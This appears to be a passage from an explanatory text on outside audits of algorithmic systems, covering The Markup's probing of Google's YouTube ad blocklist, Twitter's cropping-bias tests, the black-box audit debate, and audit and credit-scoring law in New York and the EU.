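Across a large number of observations, channels with more than a million subscribers lost advertising less often and regained it more often and faster, perhaps because YouTube gives popular videos priority for human review. A few test accounts could not have revealed this pattern. Results from a small test channel may not apply to a large one, even for the same video.

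### A blocklist with two kinds of matching

Reporters for The Markup had more direct access to a Google system that decides which search terms advertisers can use to find YouTube videos. They found the undocumented interface that Google's advertising website used to fetch results, which let them submit terms directly and see responses that the website did not display (*How We Discovered Google’s Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube*, 2021).

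The reporters first worked out what the responses meant. Twenty random strings of letters each returned an empty list with labels. About three quarters of 150 terms based on YouTube's own examples of forbidden content returned nothing, not even labels, which the reporters took to mean "blocked". On the website, both responses looked the same, as if no videos matched.

Of 86 hate terms, Google blocked 28 and returned full results for the other 58. The reporters had deliberately picked a short list of well-known terms that brought up hate videos, so these counts don't estimate the share of all hate terms that Google blocked. Altering the blocked terms slightly was more informative. When the reporters removed the spaces from 17 blocked phrases, only three stayed fully blocked. Adding an "s" also unblocked some terms. For example, Google blocked "White nationalist" but not "White nationalists".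 But it blocked anything that contained "Nazi", even inside a longer word.

The Markup suggested that Google matched some terms exactly and others anywhere in the text. That explains most of the results, and none of these investigations came much closer to stating a rule. It doesn't explain why Google allowed "Whitepride" but blocked "Whiteprideworldwide", though the longer string might have had its own entry on the list.

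Finding the rest of the list would be much harder. If Google matches a term exactly, only a query with that exact term reveals it, as with the combination lock. The reporters' queries also couldn't reveal a second stage of blocking, which a Google spokesperson said applied to individual videos. He declined to say how it worked.

### Paired faces on Twitter

Twitter used to crop tall photos automatically to fit its feed. In September 2020, users began posting images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other to see which one the preview would show. In many examples, it showed the white face. This was a sensible matched test, particularly when users swapped the faces. But nobody had planned how many pairs to try, and people were more likely to share striking results.

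Twitter's researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra then tested the model in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). Compared with equal treatment, it favored white people over Black people by 4% and women over men by 8%. The users were right about the direction of the preference, but their most striking examples suggested it was much stronger.

A user could hardly have measured such a small effect by hand. It takes about 2,400 pairs (0.25 × 1.96² / 0.02²) to estimate how often the model picks the white face to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. The company could run that many comparisons directly on its model.

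### How access disappears

Three of the projects lost their source of evidence. After the EU's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, SCHUFA put less information in its free reports, so OpenSCHUFA could no longer use new donations. In November 2020, YouTube began showing advertisements on videos whether or not the creator earned money from them, so the method that Dunna and colleagues had used no longer worked. Google responded to The Markup by blocking more terms, but the newly blocked terms returned the same response as gibberish, so anyone who repeated the test could no longer tell a blocked term from one with no matching videos.

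The effect on auditors was the same whether or not the owner intended it. An investigator who expects this should save the raw responses and finish collecting data before asking the company for comment.

Platforms also limit how fast outsiders can query them. YouTube blocked IP addresses that requested pages too quickly, so Dunna and colleagues used 50 addresses, each requesting one video per second. At that speed, one pass through 354,000 videos takes almost two hours, and they couldn't detect a status that changed and changed back between checks. YouTube declined to exempt them from the limit.

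The legal position is less clear. Dunna and colleagues cite the US Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* as establishing that scraping a website against its terms of service doesn't violate the federal computer-fraud law. That is a broad reading of the case, which concerned a police officer who misused a database he had permission to search. A platform may also have other remedies, such as closing the researcher's account.

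*Give everybody a little bit more equity* describes how YouTube creators worked together to build tools and procedures for finding what triggered demonetization. Creators have one advantage over outside researchers because they can directly see YouTube's decisions about their own videos.

### Is black-box access enough?

None of these outsiders had full black-box access to the system in use. Whether auditors should settle for that is a matter of dispute.

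Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should not rely on querying a model alone. Auditors who can see a model's weights and internal activity can search more effectively for inputs that make it fail, and can examine how it reaches its outputs. They can also retrain it slightly to bring out hidden abilities. Documents, code and training data help them choose what to test.

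In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Training data or a description of the training method can't establish how the finished model behaves, because the same data and method can produce many different models. The model's outputs are direct evidence of its behavior. An auditor can also reuse the same queries when the company replaces the model, and the company doesn't have to reveal trade secrets.

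Cen and Alur's position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need more than query access. The two papers disagree mainly about how much access auditors should get by default. Cen and Alur worry about the risks of giving too much, such as exposing private data or helping a competitor, while Casper and colleagues think that technical and legal safeguards can keep those risks low.

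The COMPAS dispute supports both sides. Rudin and colleagues could isolate the effect of age only because Northpointe had published the form of the rule, which narrowed the set of possible rules. But the published form was apparently wrong about age, and they could learn that only from the outputs.

A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez after someone miscalculated his COMPAS score. He knew his data contained an error but could not prove that it had changed the score. Here too, querying the classifier would have helped, because one query with the corrected answer would have shown whether the score changed.

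Black-box results reflect how a system behaves in practice only if the owner answers audit queries with the model in use. Cen and Alur overstate this when they write that the results are guaranteed to do so. Google's change also shows that an owner can keep answering queries but make the answers less informative.

### What the law gives auditors

Laws that require audits don't necessarily let auditors query the classifier. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. As Cen and Alur explain, the auditor must normally use historical data on real candidates. The auditor may use invented candidates only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result.

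The auditor reports how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and compares the rates. If it selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio is 0.67. The ratio depends on who applied as well as on the tool's rule, so the same tool can pass at one company and fail at another. The auditor also can't tell from it whether changing an applicant's sex would change the decision. The rules forbid auditors to infer missing information about sex or ethnicity, so candidates who did not give theirs are left out of the comparison.

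The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms and lets approved researchers apply for data that the platforms don't publish. A European Commission regulation that took effect in October 2025 sets out how to apply. Such data could help with studies like the one of YouTube, where the researchers had to infer decisions that the company already had on file. But access to records of past decisions doesn't let researchers submit inputs of their own, and they would need a further right to do that.

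European law gives rights over credit scores mainly to the person scored. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score counts as an automated decision if it largely determines whether someone gets a contract. That person can ask for human review and challenge the result. As vzbv explains, credit bureaus must also tell people which data affect their scores and how, and can't refuse simply by citing trade secrets.

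A new section of Germany's data protection law, § 37a, adds rules for scoring from November 2026, including requirements on transparency and the use of data. The federation questions whether the section will reliably cover every external credit score, and asks how people will learn how a score affected a particular loan or phone contract.
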